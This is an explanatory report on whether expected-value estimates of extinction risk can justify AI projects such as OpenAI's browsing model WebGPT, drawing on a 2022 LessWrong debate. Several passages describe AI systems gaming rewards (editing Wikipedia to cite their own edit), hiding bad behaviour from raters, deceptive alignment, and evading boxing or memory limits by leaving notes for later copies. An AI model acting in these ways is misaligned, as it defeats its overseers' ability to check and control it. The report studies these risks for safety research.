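# Can an expected-value analysis of extinction risk justify an AI project whose safety benefit is unclear?

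## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

A research team at an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory wants to build a new system. The team expects to learn something about keeping AI safe by building it. It also expects the system to do things earlier systems could not, and other laboratories will probably copy whatever works. Someone with authority over the staff and computers, perhaps a research lead or a board, must decide whether to approve the project.

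Deciding whether to build a product usually means weighing ordinary costs and benefits. The decision to build an AI system is stranger if advanced AI might kill everybody, as many people who work on AI believe it might. Even a harmless system can then matter a great deal, because of what its builders learn and how much sooner dangerous systems arrive. One way to decide is to estimate both effects, weight them by their probabilities, and approve the project only if the total is favourable. People disagree about whether this calculation can justify a project when nobody knows how large its safety benefit is, or whether it has one.

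They have argued about this in most detail in the case of WebGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2021 to answer questions by browsing the web.

### The basic terms

In this report, extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out because of advanced AI. Many writers prefer the broader term "existential risk", which also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them.

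An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that costs £20 and has a one-in-four chance of paying £100 has an expected value of £5, which is the average payout of £25 minus the £20 price. When one outcome is the death of about eight billion people, even a tiny probability produces a large expected loss. A project that raises extinction risk by a thousandth of a percentage point causes 80,000 deaths in expectation, counting only people now alive.

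The counterfactual effect of a project is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a second laboratory would have published the same technique three months later, the first laboratory's counterfactual effect is to make the technique available three months earlier. Counting only this difference reduces the first laboratory's credit for a useful discovery and its blame for a dangerous one.

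Acceleration is how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of a project. A product that attracts enough new investment to move that arrival from June 2040 to April 2040 has accelerated it by two months. People usually assume that an earlier arrival is worse because it gives safety researchers and governments less time to prepare. Some people at OpenAI disagreed, arguing that a slower start could cause problems later.

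A capability-adjacent project is one that people pursue at least partly for safety and that also makes AI systems more capable or more useful. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user did not want and also makes it easier to sell.

This last category makes even simple counts contentious. In his 2022 post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee, estimated that the company had roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) Hilton listed WebGPT and InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, among the company's recent alignment work. Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum where the post appeared, thought that most of the work on this list belonged under capabilities, and guessed that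 OpenAI had the equivalent of about ten people working full-time on safety. He added that he might be wrong. Much of the gap between 30 and 10 comes from how the two men classified projects, so a more accurate headcount would not have closed it.

### Learning from ratings, and its limits

WebGPT and InstructGPT both used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text, which is not enough to make it a helpful assistant. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare the model's answers and mark which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, simplifies the method to raters giving a thumbs up or thumbs down, and acknowledges that it works pretty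 well on current models.

RLHF runs into difficulty when the rater cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone rating a summary of a long novel has to read the novel or guess, and a rater who guesses will reward whatever looks right. The same essay predicts that RLHF will fail for this reason once models become more capable than the people supervising them, and says the worry is widely acknowledged among those who work on the method.

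Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check unaided. In one method, a model writes criticisms of an answer, so the rater can check specific complaints instead of searching for faults. To summarise a novel, another method summarises each chapter separately, so the rater has short pieces to compare. The plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published the day before Hilton's post, centred on improving the company's systems' ability to learn from human feedback and to help people evaluate AI. OpenAI aimed to build a system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems.

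Some alignment researchers think RLHF does not help safety at all. John Wentworth, a critic of Hilton's post, argued that training on approval favours any strategy that hides bad behaviour from the people giving approval, including strategies the model finds by accident. A defender in the same discussion pointed out that people are very bad at writing an explicit formula for what they want a machine to pursue, and that learning from their ratings should at least come closer. Wentworth called that a reasonable case, but said nobody knows how hard one can push such a system before it goes wrong, and that the failure will be harder to notice. So researchers disagree about whether a project built on RLHF helps or harms safety, as well as by how much.

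### Helping safety and lowering extinction risk

Even if the project's safety benefit is real and everyone agrees on it, the project might not lower extinction risk. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Say that without the project the extinction risk is 10%. The project teaches researchers a better way to supervise models, and if nothing else changed, that lesson would bring the risk down to 9.8%. But something else does change. The system impresses investors and rival laboratories, and dangerous AI arrives three months earlier than it would have. Suppose each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, because all the other safety work in the world has a month less in which to finish. Three months add 0.3 points, and the risk with the project is

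10% − 0.2% + 0.3% = 10.1%.

The project helped safety but raised extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is eight million deaths in expectation across eight billion people. If the acceleration had been one month instead of three, the project would have taught the same lesson and lowered the risk to 9.9%.

To say that a project "helps safety" is to say that it would reduce the risk if the arrival date stayed the same. To say that it "lowers extinction risk" is to count all of its effects, including any change to that date. A team can be right about the first claim, with a published method and good experiments to support it, without having shown the second. The two are easy to confuse because what the team learns about safety belongs to its own field and appears in its results, while the acceleration happens mostly in other people's budgets and research plans.

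Counterfactual effects complicate the sum further because they may reduce the benefit and the harm by different amounts. If an academic group would soon have taught the field the same lesson, but only a famous laboratory could have set off the wave of investment, then most of the 0.2 benefit disappears and most of the 0.3 harm remains. The reverse is also possible, since rivals may already have been building the same kind of product with no interest in supervising it better.

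### Where the argument took place

Hilton published his post in late August 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people worried about AI risk have long debated, and the dispute over WebGPT developed in the comments. Hilton was then a researcher at OpenAI and described himself in the discussion as WebGPT's project lead; dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him second of the WebGPT paper's eighteen authors. Habryka was head of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and had also made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, as Daniel Filan notes when introducing him in the *Filan Cabinet podcast with Oliver Habryka transcript*. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded, and had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. A May 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *15 - Natural Abstractions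 with John Wentworth*, introduces Wentworth as an independent alignment researcher, and that year he also mentored newcomers to the field in a training programme called SERI MATS.

None of the four was neutral, and those with the most inside knowledge also had the most at stake. Hilton was defending his employer and his own project, and Sam Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft of his post. Christiano had helped to create the method being criticised. METR's *Paul Christiano*, a profile by an AI evaluation organisation he once advised, credits him with leading the research on an early and influential paper about learning from human preferences. Habryka and Wentworth had no such ties, but they were judging OpenAI's internal workings as outsiders.

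In a March 2026 note, Hilton warned that many of the claims in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* no longer hold and that OpenAI's leadership has a strong tendency to make misleading statements, though he still roughly stood by an earlier assessment that most of the individual points were accurate when he wrote them. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined its safety and security committee, so he now helps oversee decisions like the one he argued about.

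### Three questions that the dispute ran together

Habryka thought WebGPT's expected effects made it one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had undertaken, and he saw no obvious safety value in it. Wentworth thought OpenAI was paying lip service to safety. He would drop that charge only for a project whose team had really considered whether it would lower the chance of extinction, early enough to cancel it if the answer was no. Christiano objected to this way of describing the disagreement. He said that many machine-learning researchers consider Wentworth's own work useless and could just as well say that Wentworth isn't really doing alignment research. He thought it more accurate to say that both sides are working on the problem and strongly disagree about what helps.

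These complaints do not answer one another, because they bear on different questions:

1. Was the project good in expectation?
2. Did anyone honestly ask that beforehand?
3. Would a "no" have stopped it?

Whether WebGPT was good in expectation depends on the probabilities a reasonable person could have assigned in 2021, before the outcome was known. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still made a bad decision. Later events can show that a forecast was inaccurate, and they may be evidence of the forecaster's skill, but they cannot by themselves show whether the choice was sensible at the time.

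Whether anyone honestly asked if the project might do net harm is a historical question, and the people who were there may remember or may have written something down. An honest inquiry can still reach the wrong answer, and a team that never considered extinction can build something that happens to lower the risk.

The last question is whether the organisation would act on an analysis that came out against the project. A junior researcher might work through the estimates carefully and honestly, conclude that the project should not go ahead, and then watch it go ahead because a product launch depends on it. This is the hardest question to find evidence on, because the answer depends on what a company would have done with a conclusion it may never have received. An insider can make an informed guess, but an outsider has to infer the answer from how the company behaved on other occasions.

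The other two questions seem to matter as well as the consequences, because a laboratory makes many such decisions. If it got WebGPT right by luck, or would have built it whatever the estimates showed, that gives little reason to trust its next decision. One commenter came close to saying that only the consequences matter, objecting that Habryka could call InstructGPT harmful on balance without claiming to know why people had worked on it. Habryka conceded that guessing at motives is unreliable, but he defended it on grounds that seem right as far as they go. He most wanted to predict how these same people would act once they had extremely powerful AI, and he thought this would depend heavily on their motives.

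## What WebGPT was and what safety benefit was claimed for it

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that searched the web before answering. GPT-3 had learned to predict text, and it would answer questions on obscure subjects fluently even when it lacked the relevant facts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, trained it to use the browser to answer questions, and required it to support its answers with passages from the pages it visited.

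### How the browser worked

At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, part of the current page, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions and the number of actions it had left. It had no other memory of what it had done. It replied with a single command to search Microsoft's Bing, click a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. An invalid command did nothing but still used up an action.

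Nakano and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how to train the local crows to bring gifts. The browser's user first searched for the subject, then opened a page about gifts from crows, quoted a passage and went back to the search results. After these four actions, 96 remained.

The system saved each quotation as a reference, along with the page's title and web domain. Browsing ended when the model stopped it, ran out of actions or reached its limit on references. If the model stopped by marking the question as nonsense or controversial, it wrote no answer. Otherwise, if it had at least one reference, it wrote its answer from the question and the quoted passages.

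### How the team trained it

GPT-3 could not produce commands in the right format, so training began with imitation. People answered questions using a graphical version of the same browser, and the model learned to issue the same commands. The team collected about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations.

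Imitation is unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it copies. The team therefore also showed raters pairs of answers to the same question, each with its references, and asked which was better. From about 16,000 of these comparisons a second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score. (The team collected around 21,500 in all and kept the rest for evaluation.) The gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

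P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

The team tried two ways of using these scores. The first was reinforcement learning, the usual last step of RLHF, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained by imitation. The penalty was needed because training too hard for a high score can produce answers that score well but that people don't like. The second was to sample up to 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score, which requires no further training but uses more computing power for every question.

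Sampling many answers and selecting the best worked better than reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, against 58% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that sampling may have won partly because the model could try many more websites and judge them with hindsight. The three models they evaluated as WebGPT did not use reinforcement learning, so the main results came from imitation followed by selection. Habryka later described the project as approximately reinforcement learning on the internet, which the team tried but did not use for those results.

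### What it could do

The largest WebGPT had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and chose the best of 64 answers. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people should not normally beat them. They acknowledged that such a model might still do so by making fewer mistakes. The demonstrators were contractors using the same browser, and the questions were the same kind the model had trained on, so the result does not show that WebGPT could beat an expert.

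Raters preferred the same model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the team removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters, who were given minimal instructions. The team trusted this figure less because WebGPT's answers were still recognizable by their style and many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

The team also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second score is needed because "I have no comment" counts as true. With one prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave that answer to 49% of the questions. With another, its answer to a question about smashing a mirror was that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's was that you might cut yourself. But another of WebGPT's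 answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Even the smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters, scored higher than the largest GPT-3 on both measures, though all the models scored lower than people.

The team believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because raters found it hard to spot subtle inventions. The lack of a direct test is a large gap for a project about helping people check a model's answers.

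### The risk of a live connection

WebGPT had access to the live web in both training and use. Nakano and colleagues warn that a system with this access that could also fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a source. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce the behavior if the model happened to try it and received a high score.

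They judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, for two reasons. The browser could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, so the model could not directly edit Wikipedia. A capable enough system might find a way around that limit, but WebGPT seemed far too weak to do so. When OpenAI announced the system, it acknowledged that even searching and following links can have side effects. It also relied on the model being weak, which it judged from experience with GPT-3.

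That seems a reasonable judgement about a model built on GPT-3, but we can infer little from it about later models. Nakano and colleagues recognised this, and thought developers should face a rising burden of proof before connecting more capable models to the web, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which are meant to catch early on any model that exploits its environment. They did not say how capable a model would have to be before the burden changed.

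### The benefit Hilton claimed

The idea for WebGPT came from people who worried about AI risk. The paper's acknowledgements thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors in language models. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI added the safety motive afterwards. When Christiano defended WebGPT in 2022, he was defending a project he had suggested. Hilton, one of the project's four joint leads, said he wanted to explore scalable oversight and truthfulness.

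The fullest case for WebGPT's safety benefit came after the system was built. Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, called WebGPT an early attempt at a truthful language model and asked readers to tell him if the whole direction was a mistake. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Hilton used "warm-up" to mean a practice problem that researchers could plausibly solve within a few years, that would lead to useful research on the way, and that resembled aligning AGI.

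Hilton thought truthfulness suited this purpose because some falsehoods are small alignment failures. He singled out "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. A model that makes such an avoidable error is failing to do what people want, whereas one that lacks the fact has a gap in its abilities. Hilton drew heavily on *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which argued that people could hold AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than they apply to one another.

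The references were WebGPT's main contribution to oversight. Without them, a rater may have to research medieval farming to tell whether an answer about it is true. With them, the rater can check whether the quoted passages support the answer, which is easier and produces more agreement between raters. But a model can learn to pick passages that raters find convincing, even when those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They hoped to reduce the problem with debate, which trains models to find evidence for and against a claim so that a person can judge between the two sides.

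Hilton put more weight on what the researchers would learn by doing the work. He told the science writer Chris Patrick, in an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, that "most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice". He said the team would learn what it took to align one model and apply that knowledge to the next, and so on until AGI. In his post, Hilton expected the practice to improve methods of learning from feedback, lead to the use of AI assistance in supervision, make models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, and show at what scale simple training methods break down.

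The last part of his case concerned the web connection. Some people worried that WebGPT would encourage research in which models act on the outside world. Hilton thought the worry deserved attention but was weakly supported:

- More capable models need less access to do harm. Restrictions would therefore have to be severe to make anyone much safer, and severe restrictions would hold back research.
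- Giving weak models some access, with monitoring, would bring problems to light while the stakes were low. It would also give laboratories experience in assessing such risks.
- If the danger turned out to be greater than he thought, researchers could pursue truthful AI in ways that involved less interaction with the world.

Hilton's first argument is strongest against a restriction that a very capable model could get around anyway, and weaker for models that could do serious damage with web access but could not escape from a closed environment. Hilton mentioned the intermediate period when such models would exist and said he had not yet heard a persuasive argument based on it. But he recommended careful thought before anyone trained a model on tasks that require it to change things in the real world.

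The second argument is stronger. Christiano agreed that if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat for reward, the example would reduce risk while doing almost no direct harm, but he did not think this was close to the main benefit of the work. The example would also help only if somebody looked for the cheating and changed their plans after finding it.

### Would the work help in worlds where we would otherwise die?

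Hilton gave his programme a measurable goal. In ordinary use, 99.9% of a system's unhedged claims should not be negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to elicit one within ten exchanges. A team could meet this goal without changing extinction risk.

Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if this process is enough to align AI, humanity probably survives, because people will see the problems and fix them. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds in which the process fails, and he concludes that anyone who wants to lower extinction risk should mostly work on those. A project that speeds up trial and error where it already works improves the odds in worlds that were probably safe anyway, and Wentworth's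 complaint is that much empirical safety work does this.

Some made-up numbers show how much this argument establishes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that trial and error works, in which case extinction risk is 5%, and a 40% chance that it fails, in which case the risk is 50%. The overall risk is

(0.6 × 5%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 3% + 20% = 23%.

Removing a tenth of the danger where trial and error works lowers the total risk by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2 points for removing a tenth where it fails. Most of the risk is therefore where trial and error fails, as Wentworth says, and work on the easier problem can lower the total by at most 3 points.

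But the two kinds of work may not be equally hard. Suppose a good empirical team could remove a fifth of the danger where trial and error works, while the same effort aimed at the harder cases would remove only a hundredth. The empirical work would then save 0.6 points and the work on harder cases 0.2. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, concentrating on the harder cases is worthwhile only to the extent that anyone can make progress there. Wentworth's argument limits how valuable some work can be, but ranking projects also requires an estimate of what each would achieve.

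Wentworth's complaint that RLHF hides bad behaviour is more serious, because it implies that a project like WebGPT could do harm even if it had no effect on when dangerous AI arrives. He compares RLHF to a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He argues that RLHF has the same effect even on models that are not very capable. WebGPT's record partly supports him, because the training rewarded convincing references and the raters could not reliably spot subtle fabrications. But the team noticed the slanted references, described them publicly and proposed a remedy, so the problem was still visible at this scale.

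References also would not help in another of Wentworth's examples, in which someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works, its owner shares it, and nobody thinks to ask whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. Every statement the AI made about the generator could be true and well sourced. Wentworth argues that people cannot learn from testing which questions to ask, and it is hard to see how they could learn this from WebGPT's method either.

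Christiano later defended work like this, including his own on RLHF, by pointing out that most fields solve their problems one at a time. He argued that researchers can hardly study RLHF's deeper failures until somebody has built it and fixed the shallow ones. Few people will work on a problem because RLHF would not fix it if nobody has tried RLHF or seen the problem. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, also use the same methods for learning from human judgements. He did not accept that RLHF hides problems in a way that stops people studying them, because researchers can still train models without it, or train a model with weak supervisors and have stronger ones check the results.

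This is a good reason to build simple versions first, and it answers the suggestion that work on easy problems can never help with hard ones. Another commenter made the related point that even if people must align the first truly dangerous system on the first attempt, they can still learn from experiments before then. But it does not follow that any particular simple version is worth building. Christiano thought that progress on RLHF did not automatically count as progress on alignment, and that each project needed an argument that it addressed an important failure.

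The conditions Hilton listed at the end of his post make the disagreement clearer. He thought truthful language models were comparatively valuable if powerful AI was 10 to 40 years away, came from methods like today's, and arrived gradually, and if alignment did not need vastly more theory. Trial and error would work under nearly the same conditions, so Wentworth could read the list as describing worlds in which humanity probably survives.

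Hilton could answer Wentworth with his fifth condition. He thought a significant part of the risk came from sources other than AI systems seeking power, including AI persuasion, deliberate misuse and dangers that nobody had yet described clearly. If so, people could learn to align AI by trial and error and still not survive, and Wentworth's first step would fail. The case that WebGPT helps would then depend on whether truthful models protect people against, say, mass persuasion, which needs separate evidence from the argument about practice.

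### Three factors in the benefit

A claim that a project "helps with safety" can be broken down into parts that are easier to question. The lesson has to be relevant to dangerous systems, somebody has to use it in time, and using it has to change what happens. For a given arrival date,

benefit = P(relevant) × P(used in time, if relevant) × reduction in extinction risk if used.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team puts the first probability at 40% and the second at 25%, and thinks the lesson would reduce extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points if people used it. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05 percentage points, or four million lives. If any factor is close to zero, the benefit is too, even if the others are large.

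Relevance is the easiest of the three to test. WebGPT was supposed to show that references help people supervise a model. A team could plant errors in answers and see whether raters catch more of them when references are included. It could then repeat the test with larger models and with raters who know less than the model does, and have experts check the raters' verdicts. If references helped less as the model improved, the lesson would probably not apply to systems more capable than their supervisors. OpenAI could have begun this comparison with the three sizes of WebGPT it had already trained. It predicted that citations would eventually stop being enough, which suggests that the relevant lesson was more likely to be about how references fail than about how well they work.

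To estimate the chance that a lesson is used in time, a team should name the people who will use it, say what they will do with it, and ask whether they would have learned it anyway. Hilton partly answered this when he said he would not have expected a version of WebGPT built purely for its capabilities to focus nearly as much on human feedback. But if nobody can act on a lesson for several years, someone else has more time to discover it. Christiano later described this problem in his own RLHF work. The argument he found most compelling against its impact was that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited until others developed RLHF anyway. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. The WebGPT team had also proposed debate as a remedy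 for slanted references.

The change in outcome is the hardest part to estimate, and Wentworth's question applies to it. A team should describe at least one course of events in which humanity dies without the lesson and survives with it. The description might be wrong, but other people could then dispute it. They could also ask whether the method adds protection that other methods lack. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI risk is much higher if different safety techniques fail under the same conditions. If every other safeguard also depends on a person recognising a good argument, supervision by references may fail when they do.

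This last factor can be negative, so an estimate that only allows for a benefit of zero or more leaves out possible harm. One commenter on Hilton's post feared that researchers would get honest answers to 98% of questions, conclude that they had solved 98% of the alignment problem, and neglect the part that mattered. Hilton agreed that the value of the work could well depend on avoiding mistakes like this.

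### Could a weaker system have taught the same lesson?

Any safety benefit from WebGPT counts in its favour only to the extent that a less capable system would not have provided it.

Much of what the team learned about references does not seem to require live browsing. Earlier systems fetched relevant documents for a language model to draw on, without letting it search and click through the web. Raters could have compared answers with sources from such a system, or from a saved collection of web pages. In support of this, Nakano and colleagues report that during reinforcement learning, writing the answer accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. They therefore gave the model extra practice at writing answers from references it had already collected, which required no new browsing and made learning about twice as efficient.

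Researchers could also have learned some of this from a smaller model. The 760-million-parameter WebGPT scored higher on truthfulness than the largest GPT-3, which has more than 200 times as many parameters. But they still needed the larger models to find out how the method's results changed with scale, and the model that beat the human demonstrators was the largest.

Other projects could have studied supervision without making a better search tool. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was training a model to continue stories without describing injuries, to test methods for making failures very rare. Hilton thought it plausible that projects like this, which choose a task in order to test a method, were the most valuable empirical work on the margin. He defended WebGPT's approach as part of a mixture of approaches. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein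 and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making models honest, or detecting their lies, on a set of models that state things they believe to be false. Honesty here means saying what the model believes, so researchers can try to improve honesty without making the model better informed. It is less clear that anyone could have built a good version of that experiment with GPT-3.

Browsing had the advantage that people could inspect every search and click behind an answer. A laboratory also has to give some model access to the outside world if it wants practice in managing that access. Hilton also wanted truthful models to compete with the best systems of their time, because an aligned AGI would have to compete with unaligned ones. A deliberately weak system cannot provide practice in building competitive models. But competitive models also attract customers and imitators, so this part of the safety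 benefit is the hardest to obtain without accelerating AI development.

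## How much risk the project could have added

In the comments on Hilton's post, Habryka and Christiano argued about four ways WebGPT might have added to extinction risk. It could have done damage while running, made dangerous AI arrive sooner, steered the field towards systems that are harder to align, or made it normal to give models access to the web. Habryka worried mostly about the last three. Christiano thought all four effects were small, though he was least sure about the effect on how soon dangerous AI would arrive.

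### Direct harm

Habryka and Christiano disagreed least about direct harm. Habryka did not think that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was risky, because the model could do so little. But he thought the safeguards were minimal, since WebGPT had to search through Bing but could then click on any link it found. Christiano thought the direct harm was close to zero.

Habryka objected to the training. He expected things to go wrong while a model was still learning, so disconnecting the finished model would come too late. He also thought the web was a bad place to learn, because it rewards a model for acting on its own initiative and many actions there have permanent effects. A chess program can lose a million games without consequence, but emails that a model sends while learning can't be taken back. WebGPT could not send emails, so this worry applied mainly to later systems that people might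 build in the same way.

### Acceleration

Habryka counted WebGPT among the work that had done most to bring dangerous AI closer. He expected browsing to make AI much more profitable, and thought most of the harm would come from other people following OpenAI's lead. The start-up Adept already seemed to be trying something similar. He guessed that the average OpenAI researcher accelerated AI about ten times as much as a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and about 100 times as much as a researcher in most other AI research organisations, such as Facebook's.

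Multipliers like these can greatly change the answer. Suppose a team makes up one ten-thousandth of the world's AI researchers, and that a year of everyone's work brings dangerous AI a year closer. The team's work that year brings it about 53 minutes closer if all researchers contribute equally, but about three and a half days closer if each member contributes as much as 100 typical researchers.

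Christiano thought almost all acceleration came from training more powerful models and from products that bring in money, excitement and further investment. WebGPT was no larger than GPT-3, so on this view it could have accelerated AI much only by becoming a product or inspiring one. Habryka thought WebGPT was already close to commercial use. They seem to have roughly agreed on how acceleration happens but disagreed about how much money and interest a browsing model would attract.

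Christiano also compared the harm with the good the project's researchers could have done on something else. If WebGPT taught nobody anything useful, he thought the main loss would be their time. The harm would matter by comparison only if they were accelerating AI much more efficiently than the average AI researcher, as Habryka believed they were. Christiano's best argument for a harm that large was that WebGPT was a cool use of AI and might draw more people in. He could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, but he did not think it had.

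### Systems that are harder to align

Unlike a model that only predicts text, a browsing model has to choose a series of actions to reach a goal, and people reward it when they like the result. Habryka thought such training would make AI systems more strategic and harder to understand, and would encourage deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Alignment research would go more slowly if the field moved towards systems like this.

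This was part of what he meant by calling WebGPT approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet". Christiano replied that the reward came from people's judgements of answers or browsing, not from long-term effects on the internet that nobody could follow. A model rewarded for the number of visitors a website attracts over a year would have to discover its own ways of influencing thousands of strangers. Nakano and colleagues scored WebGPT only on how much people would probably like its answers.

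Christiano was right about WebGPT, especially since the three models in the main results used no reinforcement learning. But his reply only partly answers Habryka, who feared rewards based on approval as well as on distant consequences. The raters compared answers and references, so a bad choice of link affected the score only if it made the answer look worse. If a later model took thousands of actions and raters still judged only the final result, they would miss far more of what it did.

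Christiano also replied to Habryka that whether training models to act made later systems more dangerous depended on what laboratories would otherwise build. It was a step in the wrong direction if they would have stopped at modest text predictors, but he thought stopping there would take far more coordination than anyone could expect. He considered the realistic alternative to be enlarging text predictors until they could transform the world. Those models would have to be much more intelligent than models trained with RLHF, and he thought they were considerably more likely to become deceptive. He was less confident when he returned to the subject later. He suspected that the difference in danger between RLHF and imitation was small for equally useful models, and said that settling the question would take experiments.

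Habryka agreed that most of the danger comes from making models smarter. He thought that rewarding a model for getting things done on the web made it smarter in the strategic sense that should worry people. Researchers could test this by comparing a browsing model with a larger text predictor that is equally useful, and measuring how often each misleads the people checking it.

### A precedent for web access

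"Boxing" an AI system means restricting its ability to affect the outside world. Habryka thought OpenAI should set an example by boxing its models, despite the drawbacks. Hilton had argued that only severe restrictions would improve safety much. Habryka thought milder ones would help too, because a model with less access would find it harder to learn how the world works or how to manipulate people. He would accept researchers provoking dangerous behaviour early, while the stakes were low, but only with strong safeguards and a clear message that such research would soon have to stop. He did not think WebGPT had sent that message. His criticism seems about half right, since the WebGPT paper called for a rising burden of proof but did not say when anyone should stop.

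Christiano thought a norm against web access could do more harm than good. An AI system intelligent enough to be dangerous with the web would probably be dangerous without it, and a laboratory that relied on isolation might end up with a system so powerful that a single leak would be catastrophic. He preferred less intelligent models with more freedom to act. For example, a model that can look things up on the web may not need to be as smart as one that must do the same job from memory. Habryka objected that intelligence is not a single quantity. People might want a system that is brilliant at one task but lacks most of the information it would need to cause trouble, and boxing, or isolating, a system is a way to control what information it has.

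They also disagreed about whether anyone's safety plans depended on boxing. Habryka thought many did. He quoted a statement in OpenAI's alignment plan that AI systems would not need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research. He also recalled the researcher Carl Shulman describing a plan to box several competing AIs, keep them from forming long-term memories and use them to make progress on alignment. A system with direct access to the web could get around the memory restriction by leaving notes for later copies of itself. But another commenter had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind. Christiano added that even under plans like Shulman's, AIs would have better opportunities to cause trouble than web access would give them, because they would have access to the laboratory's internal systems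 and would be helping to improve AI.

The harm from setting a precedent also depends on whether other laboratories would have held back if OpenAI had, and neither man offered much evidence about that. This harm is easy to count twice. If a rival copies WebGPT, its work may make dangerous AI arrive sooner, but that harm should be counted as acceleration. The harm from precedent should include only the extra danger from systems having web access, regardless of when they arrive.

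### A tenth of a percent or one percent

Christiano said he would see things very differently if WebGPT were causing more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka was sure it was, and proposed 1% as a baseline even for someone who did not think this kind of research especially risky. He argued that WebGPT was close to commercial use, was probably improving OpenAI's general ability to do reinforcement learning, and took up 4–5% of the company's research staff.

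These figures are easy to mix up because they measure different things.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Christiano | The share of OpenAI's risk above which he would view WebGPT very differently |
| 1% | Habryka | A baseline guess at WebGPT's share of that risk |
| 4–5% | Habryka | The share of OpenAI's research staff working on WebGPT |
| 10 times | Habryka | Acceleration per OpenAI researcher, compared with DeepMind |
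| 100 times | Habryka | Acceleration per OpenAI researcher, compared with most AI research organisations |

Christiano explained part of the gap between 0.1% and 1% by saying that he was counting only direct risk. He thought OpenAI's direct risk came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and from releasing AI that the public might use in unexpected ways, so a browsing version of an existing model would add little. If he included indirect risk, such as from helping OpenAI succeed or raise money, he would probably move his estimate back towards WebGPT's share of OpenAI's activities.

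By headcount, that share was 4–5%, several times higher than Habryka's baseline. By computing power, it was probably much lower, since the team started with a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already trained. Either way, Christiano's low figure depended heavily on leaving out indirect risk, which was most of what worried Habryka.

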